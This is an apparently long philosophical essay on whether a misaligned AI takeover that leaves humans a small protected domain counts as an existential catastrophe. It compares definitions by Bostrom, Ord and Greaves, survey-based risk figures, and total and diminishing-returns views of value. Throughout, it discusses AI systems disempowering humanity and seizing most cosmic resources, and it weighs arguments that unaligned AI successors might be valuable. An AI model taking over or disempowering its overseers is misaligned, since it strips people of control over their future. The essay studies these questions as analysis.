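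Calling the outcome "disempowerment" doesn't settle whether it is an existential catastrophe either. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment, and argues that many of them could fall well short of existential catastrophe. In the test case, humans have lost all power over the universe but kept full power over their own affairs, so whether they are disempowered depends on which sense is meant.

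### How much has to be lost

None of these definitions contains a number. The nearest thing to one is in a footnote by another philosopher. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, writes the expected-value test as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

Here V is value, E[V] is its expected amount before the event, X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction, and α is "a large fraction". So the test compares the loss from C with the loss from extinction. Greaves suggests α might be 90%, but says 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks the vagueness is good because the concept itself is vague.

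To apply this to a protected domain, we can take a linear view and assume that whatever the AI does with its own part is worth nothing. If humanity could expect a share *s* before the takeover and keeps a share *k* after it, the fraction lost is 1 − *k*/*s*. If humanity keeps one star, *k* is 10⁻²², so the loss exceeds 50% unless *s* was already below 2 × 10⁻²², which would mean that humanity had almost no prospects to lose. Under these assumptions, keeping only one star system is an existential catastrophe at any threshold anyone is likely to propose.

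A domain of 10%, which would contain two billion galaxies by Ord's count, is much harder to classify because the loss depends on the share humanity could have expected. If humanity had been certain to get everything (which nobody believes), the loss is 90%, and this exceeds Greaves's 50% threshold and equals the 90% one. If it had an even chance of getting everything and otherwise nothing, its expected share was 50%, and keeping 10% loses 80% of that. If the chance was 15%, the loss is a third, which is not a catastrophe under either threshold.

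If the chance was only 2%, keeping 10% is a fivefold gain. Cotton-Barratt and Ord have a name for this too. They call an event after which there is much more expected value than before an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. An AI that seized nine-tenths of the universe could therefore be among the best things ever to happen to humanity, if the odds beforehand had been bad enough. (Gloom alone won't do it on their version, because they mean objective probabilities. Greaves leans towards the probabilities that the evidence supports.)

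Bostrom's wording doesn't settle the 10% case. A flawed realization achieves "a small part" of the possible value, while an existential success realises "a reasonably large part" of humanity's potential before the universe runs down. A tenth could fit either description. Online commenters have drawn the line in very different places. One, on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about how much priority existential risk deserves, said that being locked into worlds less than 10% as good counts as existential catastrophe. Another, on Nesov's 2025 post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, required a loss of more than 99.999%, arguing that even 1% of humanity's potential would be an unbelievably good future. By that standard, keeping more than about 200,000 galaxies would not be an existential catastrophe, but keeping only the Milky Way would be.

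*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that it would make sense to care only about avoiding existential catastrophe if likely futures were either extremely good or nearly worthless. A future in which humanity keeps 10% of cosmic resources is neither, and classifying it as a catastrophe or not leaves out most of what matters about it.

### The best future or the expected one

Ord chose not to say exactly how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, but he mentions two approaches in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. Potential could be the value of the best future still open to us, or the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy.

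The best-future reading seems natural for the test case, which stipulates that the division is final, so the best remaining future is a very good star system. It works badly for any real takeover, because nobody could be sure that the AI would never relent. Greaves gives the example of a global dictatorship that humanity has about a 1% chance of overthrowing. On this reading, humanity's potential is intact because the best future is still possible, even though humanity has about a 99% chance of never overthrowing the dictatorship. She adds that hardly anything becomes strictly impossible, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle undo even extinction.

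Greaves also rejects the reading that assumes humanity follows the best policy. She says many of the scenarios people fear, such as a locked-in dictatorship, are catastrophes precisely because humanity will not follow that policy. This objection has less force for an AI takeover that confines people to a small domain, because their potential would be small even if they followed the best policy within it.

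Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, amounts to expected value. Carlsmith points out that if existential catastrophe is defined by expected value, bad news could count as one, such as the discovery that the universe is much smaller than anyone thought. Greaves avoids this by considering what an event would bring about and ignoring what it would reveal. If humans had lived in their domain for a century and then learned that the AI would never let them out, the takeover would be the catastrophe on her account, and the discovery would only be evidence of it.

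A definition that uses objective probabilities may also change the date of the catastrophe. If an AI takeover had become almost inevitable ten years before it happened, humanity would have lost most of its expected value at that point, and the takeover itself would add little to the loss. The earlier date might be when somebody trained or released a particular system.

### Whether the AI counts as humanity

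Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life. Ord says that his term should include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to, and *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as saying that he doesn't mean to exclude the value of other animals or the environment. Such breadth is useful because humanity would otherwise count as extinct if people's descendants changed so much that biologists would call them another species.

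But a misaligned AI also comes from Earth, and it may well be a moral agent. If it fills the galaxies with flourishing minds and leaves the solar system to humans, humanity in Bostrom's sense still has everything, with one branch of it living in the solar system. Greaves goes further, saying in a note that even if an AI that felt nothing replaced humans altogether, this need not be an existential catastrophe, provided the AI went on to create many beings who lived well.

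The verdict changes if the AI fills the galaxies with unfeeling machinery. Bostrom gives almost this case as an example of a flawed realization, a future in which machines without consciousness replace biological minds and there is great wealth with nobody to enjoy it. If the AI fills the galaxies with suffering, the loss in Greaves's inequality can be greater than the loss from extinction, however happy the humans are.

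So anyone who calls the test case an existential catastrophe without asking what the AI does with its share must be assuming that share is worth little. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* makes this assumption explicit. It counts disempowerment by a "valueless superintelligence" as an existential catastrophe even if humans survive, and suggests that people often use the term this way in practice.

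A commenter on Nesov's post argued that the assumption undermines itself, because an AI that leaves humans the solar system evidently doesn't have wholly alien values and so will probably do broadly good things with everything else. But sparing humans is only weak evidence of this. An AI might do so because somebody had paid it to, or because it had a narrow restraint against killing, and we couldn't infer from either motive what it would build in an empty galaxy. Carlsmith is also sceptical that any sufficiently intelligent system will discover what is right and pursue it. Becoming more intelligent wouldn't make a program built to lose at chess start trying to win, for example.

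### A civilisation that stays at home

Humans could end up with the same 10⁻²² share without the AI if they spread through the solar system, decided that one star was enough and left the others empty. They would live just as well as in the case with the AI.

Under Bostrom's definition, staying home can be an existential catastrophe even if humanity chooses it. His flawed realizations include futures in which humanity develops mature technology but fails to put it to good use. He also says that if a reliable genie granted humanity any future it wanted, we would face one more existential risk, that of choosing badly. But a flawed realization must also be irremediable, so staying home may not qualify. If people change their minds after a million years, they will have lost about three million galaxies out of 20 billion, or 0.015%, and Bostrom regards a delay of several million years as brief.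 Their choice becomes a catastrophe only if they make it binding, or keep renewing it until most of the galaxies are out of reach.

Greaves notes that never settling space is more naturally a non-event, although an event that made settlement far less likely, such as an unbreakable treaty against leaving the solar system, could still qualify as an existential catastrophe. If humanity had always been unlikely to settle space, the expected value of its future was never high enough to fall very far.

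Carlsmith comes closest to giving consent a role, by limiting his premise about AI to unintentional disempowerment. He thinks sharing power with AIs may eventually be the right path, but he wants people to choose it deliberately and with full knowledge. His definition of catastrophe doesn't include this limit and concerns only the value of the trajectories.

The comparison gives a reason to keep "potential" separate from expected value. If the stay-at-homes are very unlikely ever to leave, their expected future is about as small as that of people whom an AI has confined to a protected domain, even though the stay-at-homes could leave tomorrow. Greaves argues that any line between real and merely theoretical possibilities must depend on probabilities. She may be right, but the relevant probability could be the chance of succeeding if people tried, which is high for the stay-at-homes and close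 to zero for the people in the protected domain.

Definitions based purely on value can also rank the voluntary retreat as a worse catastrophe than the AI takeover. The retreat leaves the other galaxies empty, so the takeover produces more value if the AI does anything worthwhile with them. Many people will think this ranking is backwards, including a commenter on Nesov's post who found it unintuitive to call a civilisation doomed if it was flourishing and had decided that other galaxies would take too many resources.

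### What the wording does to risk figures

Alongside his 20% chance of extinction, Nesov gave perhaps 2% to humanity getting a significant part of the cosmic endowment, and 1% to futures that warp humanity in ways people would reject on reflection. That leaves about 77% for survival with a sliver. Depending on what "doom" means, these beliefs yield very different headlines:

| What counts as "doom" | Probability on Nesov's beliefs |
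|---|---|
| Human extinction | 20% |
| Extinction, or a future that people would reject on reflection | 21% |
| Every outcome in which humans fail to get a significant share | 98% |
| The same, except where the AIs' own civilisation is good enough to count as success | Anything up to 98% |

Nesov's post argues that people exploit this gap, often without noticing. The title refers to the motte-and-bailey, a form of argument in which someone enjoys the benefits of a bold claim (the bailey) but retreats to a modest one (the motte) under attack. A low probability of doom, meaning extinction or something close to it, is fairly easy to defend, but listeners may take it as the much bolder claim that humanity will probably have a great future. Nesov cites Ben Mann of Anthropic, who gave his probability of "x-risk" as 0–10% in an interview. Nesov says this was a relatively unusual claim if Mann meant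 the term in Bostrom's sense. Someone may also do the reverse by announcing a very high probability of doom and letting the audience imagine everyone dying, while privately thinking that extinction is at most 50% likely.

Nesov suggests dropping the term "doom" and giving separate figures for extinction and permanent disempowerment. This is good advice, but "x-risk" is less well defined than he says. Under Bostrom's definition, no one can put a figure on it without first deciding how much the AIs' part of the universe is worth, as the last row of the table shows.

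Others would rather change the definition. One commenter pointed out that an "existential" war is one that may destroy a country, and that calling a war existential because it might limit the country's future growth would seem dishonest. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp criticise the field for defining existential risk by the loss of very large amounts of value instead of by extinction, an approach they call techno-utopian. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about the word, but thinks it shows only that the broader concept could use a different name. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" whenever that term is enough, because everybody understands it.

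Published estimates use different definitions. Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% by 2070 is for existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI, with or without survivors. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites extinction estimates of about 4% from the forecasting site Metaculus and 1% from a survey of superforecasters. Greenblatt's 25% is the probability of extinction if a takeover happens. Someone could accept all these estimates without contradiction.

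The best-known survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Katja Grace and colleagues, combines the outcomes in one question, asking for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, or 10% when the question specified that the cause was human inability to control advanced AI. The wording is narrower than Bostrom's in one respect, because "the human species" leaves out successors. Respondents also have to decide for themselves whether the test case, which is as permanent as extinction, counts as "similarly" severe. Depending on that judgment, someone with Nesov's beliefs could honestly answer 21% or 98%.

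Forethought's *Better Futures* defines existential catastrophe as a "near-total loss of value", and cites this survey among its evidence for how likely people think we are to avoid one. The survey is weak evidence for this, because a researcher who expected humans to live comfortably on one star, and didn't consider that severe, would have given a low probability while expecting nearly all the value to be lost.

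### What to tell the public

Soares and Christiano argued about this in 2023, at the end of an exchange about whether an AI would care slightly about humans. Soares had been warning people that literally everyone would die if nobody intervened competently. He understood Christiano to object that this was too confident, because Soares himself saw some chance that AIs would keep people around. Most people care much less about distant galaxies than Soares does, so on this view the blunt and honest message would be that they have a decent chance of dying and that humanity has a greater chance of losing the cosmos.

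Soares replied that the survival scenarios he had in mind would strike most people as death, since most people he meets doubt that an upload would be them. If industry destroyed their bodies and an AI later ran a copy of their minds, they would say they had died, whether the copy lived in an alien zoo or in a lovely future arranged by distant benefactors. He also thought these scenarios unlikely, so he hadn't considered them worth a caveat. But he conceded that leaving them out might mislead people, and considered adding footnotes. Christiano answered that the distinction between storage and death was important if an AI cared enough about humans to give them a trillionth of its resources. At a billionth, he didn't think people had to die at all.

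Soares is probably right about what most people would call death, but his reply doesn't cover the test case, where the same people go on living in the same bodies and no ordinary speaker would say they had died. The dispute therefore depends partly on how likely this kind of survival is compared with the stranger kinds, and Soares and Nesov disagree about that. Soares can sincerely tell an audience that he expects them to die, while someone with Nesov's beliefs would have to tell them that they will probably live but that humanity will probably never own much beyond its own star.

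## Total-value views: the share kept and the value of the rest

The total view ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing, so someone who holds it can at least try to calculate how bad the test case is. The sum includes the people in the protected domain and anyone who lives in the AI's galaxies. Many statements of the argument leave out the AI's galaxies, but most of the disagreement is about them.

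### From delay to permanent loss

The best-known figures come from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonization. Bostrom took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, to contain 10¹³ stars. If each star supported ten billion people in ordinary bodies, 10²³ people could live there at once. If people ran as programs on computers powered by starlight, each star could support about 10²⁵ of them, and every century of delay would forgo roughly 10³⁸ lives.

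Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should still put safety ahead of speed, and by safety he meant the probability that colonisation eventually happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small fraction of that time, whereas extinction wastes all of it. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Other writers have since used the phrase more broadly. According to the EA Forum glossary entry *Astronomical waste*, people now typically use it to mean the value lost through failed or flawed expansion. A protected domain fits this wider sense well if the AI does nothing worthwhile with its own part, because every star but one would then never be put to good use.

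Spelled out, the argument that the test case is a near-total loss runs as follows:

1. The value of an outcome is its total wellbeing.
2. At large scales, twice the resources, used equally well, yield twice the wellbeing.
3. Humans permanently keep only a share *f* of the resources.
4. The AI produces no wellbeing with the rest.
5. So the outcome has only a fraction *f* of the value that humanity could have achieved.

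The claim about resources follows fairly naturally from the claim about value. A happy society in one galaxy is no less happy because another exists a billion light years away, so a person adding up wellbeing can count each region separately. Forethought characterizes linear views as those on which each large enough region of space and time contributes to the total independently of the others.

The numbers are then brutal. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, Forethought's essay puts an ideal society spread across the whole Milky Way at one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In value terms, the gap between keeping Earth and keeping nothing is too small to notice beside the gap between keeping Earth and keeping everything. (A linear view also recommends giving up the ideal Milky Way for any chance better than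 one in 20 billion of the best future, with extinction otherwise, which many people regard as a reason to reject linear views.)

By Bostrom's estimates, the energy of a single star could simulate 10²⁵ people on computers, a hundred times as many as the entire supercluster could support in biological bodies. A total utilitarian should therefore see keeping even one star as a vast improvement on the present, but also as a vast loss compared with using the same technology everywhere.

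Forethought's introduction to its *Better Futures* series lists misaligned AI takeover beside human extinction as a "roughly zero-value" future, which assumes that the AI produces nothing of value. But its calculation about the Milky Way holds only if nobody would otherwise put the remaining galaxies to extremely good use. According to a note in the same essay, a society run by AI systems could come close to the best feasible future if those systems found the right moral view and acted on it.

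### Adding the AI's part

To include the AI's galaxies, treat the cosmic endowment as one unit of resources. Let *h* be the value per unit in human hands and *a* the value per unit in the AI's. The total is then

V = *f*·*h* + (1 − *f*)·*a*

The table gives V as a fraction of *h*, the total if humans had kept everything, for four sizes of domain and four guesses about the AI.

| Domain left to humans | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.01*h* | *a* = *h* | *a* = −0.01*h* |
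|---|---|---|---|---|
| One star (*f* = 10⁻²²) | 10⁻²² | 0.01 | 1 | −0.01 |
| The Milky Way (*f* = 5 × 10⁻¹¹) | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.01 | 1 | −0.01 |
| 1% of the endowment | 0.01 | 0.0199 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 50% of the endowment | 0.5 | 0.505 | 1 | 0.495 |

If *a* is zero, the linear argument stands. If the AI's galaxies are worth even a hundredth as much as humanity's would have been, they supply nearly all the value, and the people on their star account for about one part in 10²⁰ of it. If the AI does as well as humans would have done, the total is no lower than if humanity had kept everything. If the AI's part has even slightly negative value, the total is negative too, however good life is in humanity's domain.

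The top two rows are almost identical outside the first column. Moving from a star to a galaxy multiplies humanity's holding by about half a trillion, but changes the total only as much as raising *a* from 1% of *h* to 1.000000005%. Nobody can estimate the value of an alien civilisation that precisely. For domains of this size, whether the total is good or bad therefore depends almost entirely on *a*. The share starts to matter only when *f* is comparable to *a*/*h*, as in the third row, where 1% in human hands doubles the total in one column and changes it from negative to barely positive in another.

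The formula also allows a more precise comparison with extinction. If the AI had killed everyone and used all the resources itself, the total would have been *a* and the loss from takeover *h* − *a*. With a protected domain, the loss is (1 − *f*)(*h* − *a*). Sparing humans therefore recovers a fraction *f* of the loss, whatever the AI does with the remainder. When *f* is small, the outcome is in that sense "nearly as bad as extinction" even for someone who thinks the AI's civilisation would be quite good, though that person would also consider extinction at the AI's hands a smaller loss.

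People in the domain who believed all this would have odd priorities, since they should happily give up half their star if the AI agreed to turn one other star, out of 10²², over to minds as happy as theirs. A reader of Soares and Bensinger's *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022) suggested a similar trade between humans and aliens. Civilisations might want such different things that each could satisfy the other with little sacrifice. Humans would change the shape of their computer parts, the aliens would add whatever feature of thought makes a mind conscious, and otherwise dead galaxies would fill with joyful life. However, such a trade requires two powers able to bargain, and people in a protected domain would have very little to offer an AI that already owned everything else. The extra feature would also have to bring joy, since consciousness alone could just as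 well bring misery.

### What an AI's galaxies would be worth

Soares and Bensinger's essay sorts futures into seven bins by what happens across the whole reachable universe. The right-hand column applies these bins to the test case, in which humans keep one star and live well there.

| Bin | How good the future is | What the AI would have to do with its part |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | Use it about as well as anyone could |
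| Weak Utopia | More than 5% lost, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations | Create something at least that good |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 | Create enough decent lives |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | Fill it with minds whose lives add little or nothing on balance |
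| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | Build machinery that feels nothing |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | Create more misery than the rest can make up for |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physics allows | Pursue something close to the worst outcome possible |

The star humanity keeps affects which of Soares's bins the future falls into only when the value of the AI's part is almost exactly on the boundary between two bins. If the AI's part is unfeeling machinery, Soares would call the whole future Unconscious Meh, even with billions of people living in a common-sense utopia.

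A larger domain could qualify as a Weak Utopia. Soares thinks that permanently forgoing superintelligence would make the future orders of magnitude worse, which implies that the best uses of matter are far better than the "merely human" civilisations that define Weak Utopia. If they are more than a hundred times better, then people who kept 1% of the endowment and put it to those uses would be in a Weak Utopia even if the rest were lifeless. They would need superintelligent help that served their aims, and an AI that had just taken over might well not allow that.

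If AI is misaligned, Soares estimates about a 90% chance of a universe largely without conscious experience and about a 10% chance of an outcome that is positive on balance. His probability of a Strong Dystopia rounds to zero in every scenario. He calls the numbers off the cuff. For comparison, he gives humans about an 82% chance of reaching at least a Weak Utopia if they never build superintelligence and aliens don't interfere.

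Soares is pessimistic about *a* because of how he thinks minds acquire their goals. Evolution selected creatures for leaving descendants, and in a social species this produced attachments and sympathies that other evolved creatures might partly share. Developers train AIs to be capable, and Soares expects the resulting goals to overlap much less with ours. He pictures an AI that covers the galaxies with copies of some tiny molecular shape that happens to satisfy it best. He also suspects that consciousness was something of an accident of human evolution. He is 90% confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious.

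That last claim rests on a theory of consciousness that the essay mentions but does not explain, so it deserves less confidence than its precision suggests. Soares's notion of value is also broader than total wellbeing. He thinks people might decide on reflection that a universe full of strange evolved creatures who feel nothing is better than an empty one, whereas both have zero value on the total view.

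Some of the disagreement is about words. One reader objected that misaligned AI is bad by definition, so asking how good its future would be is rather pointless. The reply was that "misaligned" meant only that the AI had permanently taken control and done something other than exactly what we wanted, which could be anything from quite similar to wildly different. But an AI that did just what people wanted without being steered there would count as aligned by default. The definition therefore excludes the most favourable cases, though it still allows a wide range of values between *a* = 0 and *a* = *h*.

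Paul Christiano is relatively hopeful here, as he was about an AI's kindness. In 2018 he defined a "good successor" as an AI he would rather hand the world to than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. For a total utilitarian, that means *a* is at least 0.9*h*. Pressed for a number, he guessed that letting unaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover 25% of the expected value that humanity lost by building it. He added that with more thought his estimate could fall to zero or rise above 90%.

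His reasons have little to do with whether the AI itself is conscious. According to the summary of his argument in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he separates whether an AI deserves moral consideration from whether it would be desirable for it to inherit the universe, though the two questions are related in a complicated way. We owe animals consideration, for example, but don't want to put them in charge. In discussion he said that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences, because it will shape everything else to fit those preferences. If it wants galaxies full of some object that happens to have pleasant feelings, there will probably still be little happiness, because nobody is trying to produce it.

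His main example of a possible good successor is deliberately implausible. In it, researchers simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation a little less mature than ours, then let its members out and give them control. He finds the golden rule compelling here, since we would want the same treatment if we were inside the simulation. He still preferred aligned AI to such a successor, because it leaves people free to hand over control later and avoids the risk of a mistaken handover that nobody can reverse.

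If humanity would otherwise have used everything well, Christiano's 25% (*a* = 0.25*h*) means a loss of three quarters of the value. That counts as an existential catastrophe at Greaves's 50% threshold but not at her 90% one, whether humanity keeps a star or a galaxy.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 essay written partly from a total utilitarian perspective, goes further than Christiano. Its author suggests that unaligned AIs could be even more utilitarian than humans, because most humans aren't utilitarians, consciousness doesn't seem rare or special, and AIs that learn from human writing will probably pick up human moral concepts. If so, *a* might be as large as *h* or larger, and alignment work would have uncertain, perhaps even neutral, value to a total utilitarian.

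The critics who answered *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* mostly argued about where value comes from. One thought that nearly all of it would come from people deliberately trying to create good lives, and very little from the by-products of economic activity. This critic added that even two agents who both tried to maximise good experience could disagree about what was best, and each might think the other achieved perhaps a hundredth as much value as it did per unit of computing, or less. The critic expected thoughtful humans to agree more after reflection than humans and AIs would. The author replied that happiness counts the same whether someone sought it selfishly or altruistically, and that a vast population of fairly poor AIs might contain more of it than a small population of very rich humans.

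The point about numbers is valid but limited. Bostrom's figures imply that a star could support 10¹⁵ times as many people running as programs as people with bodies, so a humanity that insisted on bodies could achieve far less per star than an AI that liked creating happy digital people. The critic replied that ten billion selfish humans and a civilisation of selfish AIs would both produce trivial value compared with anyone who set out to produce it, so the argument still depends on who would try to create value.

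Another commenter offered a toy model in which a million possible moral outlooks fit humanity's general concepts, and yours is one of them. Humans as a group hold a thousand of these, including yours because you are human, and the AIs hold a thousand drawn at random. Each group divides its resources equally among the outlooks it holds. Under human control, your outlook gets a thousandth of everything. Under AI control, it has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being among those held, so its expected share is a millionth. In this model *a* is a thousandth of *h*, even though the AIs are as moral as people.

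That is a good reply to anyone who infers *a* = *h* from our ignorance of what AIs would value, but it depends on outlooks being worthless by one another's standards. If a thousand different moral outlooks would all approve of most happy societies, much of the gap disappears. The reply also measures value by your own outlook, which a total utilitarian will think is correct but someone more modest about their own views may not.

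In 2026 an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum used a high estimate of *a* to attack the longtermist case against accelerating AI. It argued that Bostrom's reasoning applies to disasters that leave nobody to settle the universe. An asteroid would do that, but AIs that replaced humanity would presumably build a civilisation and spread. On this view, eight billion deaths would be an absolute disaster, but a local one, and not on the same scale as preventing 10²³ future lives. Bostrom's own conclusion, read literally, supports this argument, because an AI that takes everything makes eventual colonisation close to certain.

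A critic answered that this works only if the AIs' future is worth almost exactly as much as humanity's. On the essay's figures, eight billion lives are about one part in ten trillion of 10²³, so if the two futures differ in value by more than that, the difference outweighs the deaths. This is right about the actual difference but less so about the expected one. Someone with no idea which future would be better could put the expected difference at zero, however large the actual difference might be. But few people are that unsure, and even a slight lean either way makes the expected difference astronomical. Because it is uncertain which future would be better, Christiano in 2018 called the question of which AIs are good successors his best guess at the highest-impact question in moral philosophy.

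Another reply raised a case the essay did not cover, an engineered pandemic that kills everyone before AIs can run power stations. That would leave no successor, so even a reader who accepts the essay has reason to be careful about which disasters faster progress makes more likely.

The essay grants that mass death is terrible. But nobody dies in the test case, so by the essay's reasoning a total utilitarian would have almost nothing to regret.

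### When the AI's part contains suffering

The total value can also be negative. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, and people who study large-scale suffering worry that an AI might find it useful for the same reason. An AI running the industry of billions of galaxies would need huge numbers of subordinate programs and machines. If workers that could suffer did the job best, an AI that didn't care about suffering would build them, without the evolved sympathy that sometimes restrains humans. How likely this is depends largely on how simple a mind can be and still suffer. If suffering requires an elaborate model of oneself, few workers would suffer, but if simple processes are enough, an indifferent AI could create suffering everywhere without noticing.

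Very little misery in the AI's part would cancel the good in the human domain. If humans have one star and the AI's part is otherwise neutral, one star's worth of equally intense misery among the AI's 10²² stars brings the total to zero. If a billionth of the AI's resources went to such misery, it would outweigh the happiness in the human domain ten trillion times over. On the total view, happy minds elsewhere in the AI's part could compensate for this.

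Such an outcome is worse than extinction only if extinction would have prevented it. If the same AI would otherwise have killed everyone and built the same workers, sparing humans makes the total slightly better by adding the happy lives around one star. But if humanity would otherwise have died out before anyone built the AI, and the galaxies would have stayed empty, a total utilitarian should prefer the extinction, even though every human in the test case has a wonderful life.

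Alien civilisations may settle the galaxies that humanity leaves empty, which complicates the comparison. If they would eventually have reached 80% of those galaxies and used them as well as humans would, then extinction without a successor leaves a future worth 0.8*h*. An AI that takes those galaxies first and achieves Christiano's 0.25*h* is therefore much worse than extinction without a successor, even if nobody suffers.

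Suffering counts against human control too, since humans might spread animal farming, wild animals in pain or badly treated digital minds across the galaxies. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Brian Tomasik, who has written extensively about reducing suffering, gives only 52% to the claim that human-controlled AI would in expectation lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Someone who shared Tomasik's view and cared only about reducing suffering would have little reason to care whether humans or uncontrolled AI got the stars. A total utilitarian also counts happiness, which Tomasik's estimate doesn't cover.

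### Where the sum could go wrong

The constant rate at which resources become wellbeing is an approximation. According to Forethought's essay, returns could rise or fall at some scales for practical reasons, but they are nearly constant overall because the universe looks much the same everywhere once the regions are large enough. One star is well below that scale. If the best use of matter is a computer the size of a sugar cube running a brief moment of bliss, a star can hold its full proportion of them, but if it is something that needs a whole galaxy, the people in the domain can't build even one. Even if a domain of one star were a million times as productive as the average, its occupants would still have only 10⁻¹⁶ of what humanity could have achieved with everything.

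The value of *h* is a more serious uncertainty. The linear argument assumes that humanity would use its galaxies ideally, which researchers at Forethought doubt. They expect a few uses to be far better than almost all the others. As evidence, they mention a survey in which more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

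They also offer a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future has only about 3% of the maximum value. If we expect humans to achieve that much, an AI that achieved 1% would do about a third as well, and its takeover would lose two thirds of the expected value instead of 99%. On this view, people who are more pessimistic about humanity's future should be less upset by a takeover.

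Whether AIs can have wellbeing depends partly on what wellbeing is. If it consists of pleasant experience, an AI that feels nothing has none, and the galaxies it controls are worth nothing unless it creates other minds that do feel. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, even an unfeeling AI might have a great deal of it. If it requires friendship, knowledge and achievement, a galaxy of programs that feel bliss and do nothing else might be nearly worthless, though it would be close to ideal on the first account. These accounts mostly have the same implications for how to help people today, because money, health and education improve wellbeing on all of them, but they have different implications for minds designed from scratch.

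The total also depends on how wellbeing is counted. A single AI mind that controls 20 billion galaxies and has satisfied its one great desire might count as one contented individual, in which case the eight billion people on their star could easily supply most of the wellbeing in the universe. If the AI's wellbeing grows with the size of its mind, or if it consists of countless smaller minds, those people supply practically none. The total view needs a way of counting but doesn't specify one, and the choice can change *a* by twenty orders of magnitude.

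Suppose, finally, that all these doubts resolve in the AI's favour, and its galaxies fill with minds as happy and as numerous as humans would have been. Total value is then as large as it could have been under human control, so on the total view humanity's confinement is not a catastrophe of any kind. Even if humans had kept nothing and died, little would have been lost beyond the lives cut short. Many people will think this shows something is wrong with the view. A total utilitarian can answer that we are picturing cold machines and calling them happy, and that if we really imagined 20 billion galaxies of friendship, discovery and delight, we would mind less who was enjoying them. That answer has some force, but it doesn't address many people's objection, which is about what happened to the humans.

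## Views on which more resources add less and less value

If humans kept only one star out of 10²², it could still be home to a hundred billion people who are free, at peace and wonderfully happy. Few of us would call such a future almost worthless, although on a linear view humans would have kept almost nothing of value. One way to defend this reaction is to deny that value is proportional to resources. If the first star adds a great deal and later ones add less and less, humanity could lose nearly all the stars and still keep much of what matters.

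### A small utopia or a long shot

Forethought compares a guarantee of its common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people live within the solar system, with a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. A near-best future has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one. On a linear view, the utopia has about 10⁻²² of the best feasible value and the gamble has an expected value of about 10⁻⁵ of it, so the gamble is nearly 10¹⁷ times better. Most people would find that conclusion absurd.

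Gambles like this can also define what it means to keep half the value of the future. Forethought gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Any other future has value *p* if it is as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. Anyone who thinks the test case keeps half of the achievable value should therefore be indifferent between leaving humans their star and a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction. Forethought calls a future "mostly great" if its value is at least 0.5.

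People may refuse the coin toss for a reason unrelated to value, such as thinking it wrong to risk everybody's life. Forethought allows for this by distinguishing gambles we should take from gambles we should hope for. Someone with a linear view could consistently accept a moral rule against taking the long shot. But they would still have to regard the long shot as the better prospect, which seems wrong.

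### Diminishing returns and ceilings

A value function assigns a number to each outcome. It is concave if each extra unit of resources adds less value than the one before, and bounded above if there is a ceiling that value can never exceed. A function can be concave without having a ceiling. The logarithm, for example, rises by the same amount every time resources multiply by ten, so with enough resources it exceeds any fixed number.

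Two made-up functions show how much this matters. Let *n* be the number of stars, out of 10²², that humans keep and use well:

- Logarithmic: V = log(1 + *n*) / log(1 + 10²²)
- Bounded: V = 1 − 2⁻ⁿ

Under the logarithmic function, each tenfold increase in stars adds about 4.5 percentage points. Under the bounded function, each additional star halves the remaining gap to the upper bound.

| What humans keep | Linear value | Logarithmic value | Bounded value |
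|---|---|---|---|
| One star | 10⁻²² | 1.4% | 50% |
| Ten stars | 10⁻²¹ | 4.7% | 99.9% |
| One galaxy | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 53% | Almost exactly 100% |
| 1% of the endowment | 1% | 91% | Almost exactly 100% |
| 50% of the endowment | 50% | 99% | Almost exactly 100% |

Diminishing returns alone don't keep the test case from counting as an existential catastrophe. On the logarithmic function, humans who keep one star still lose more than 98% of the value, although those who keep 1% of the endowment lose only 9%. Someone who accepted this function should also take large risks, such as giving up the small utopia for a 2% chance of the whole endowment and a 98% chance of extinction.

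A single star is worth far more under the bounded function, which gives it half of the full value. A guarantee of one star would therefore have the same expected value as an even chance of humanity getting everything or going extinct. But this depends on where the curve levels off. If it took an average galaxy to reach half of the full value, one star would be worth about 1.4 trillionths of the full value.

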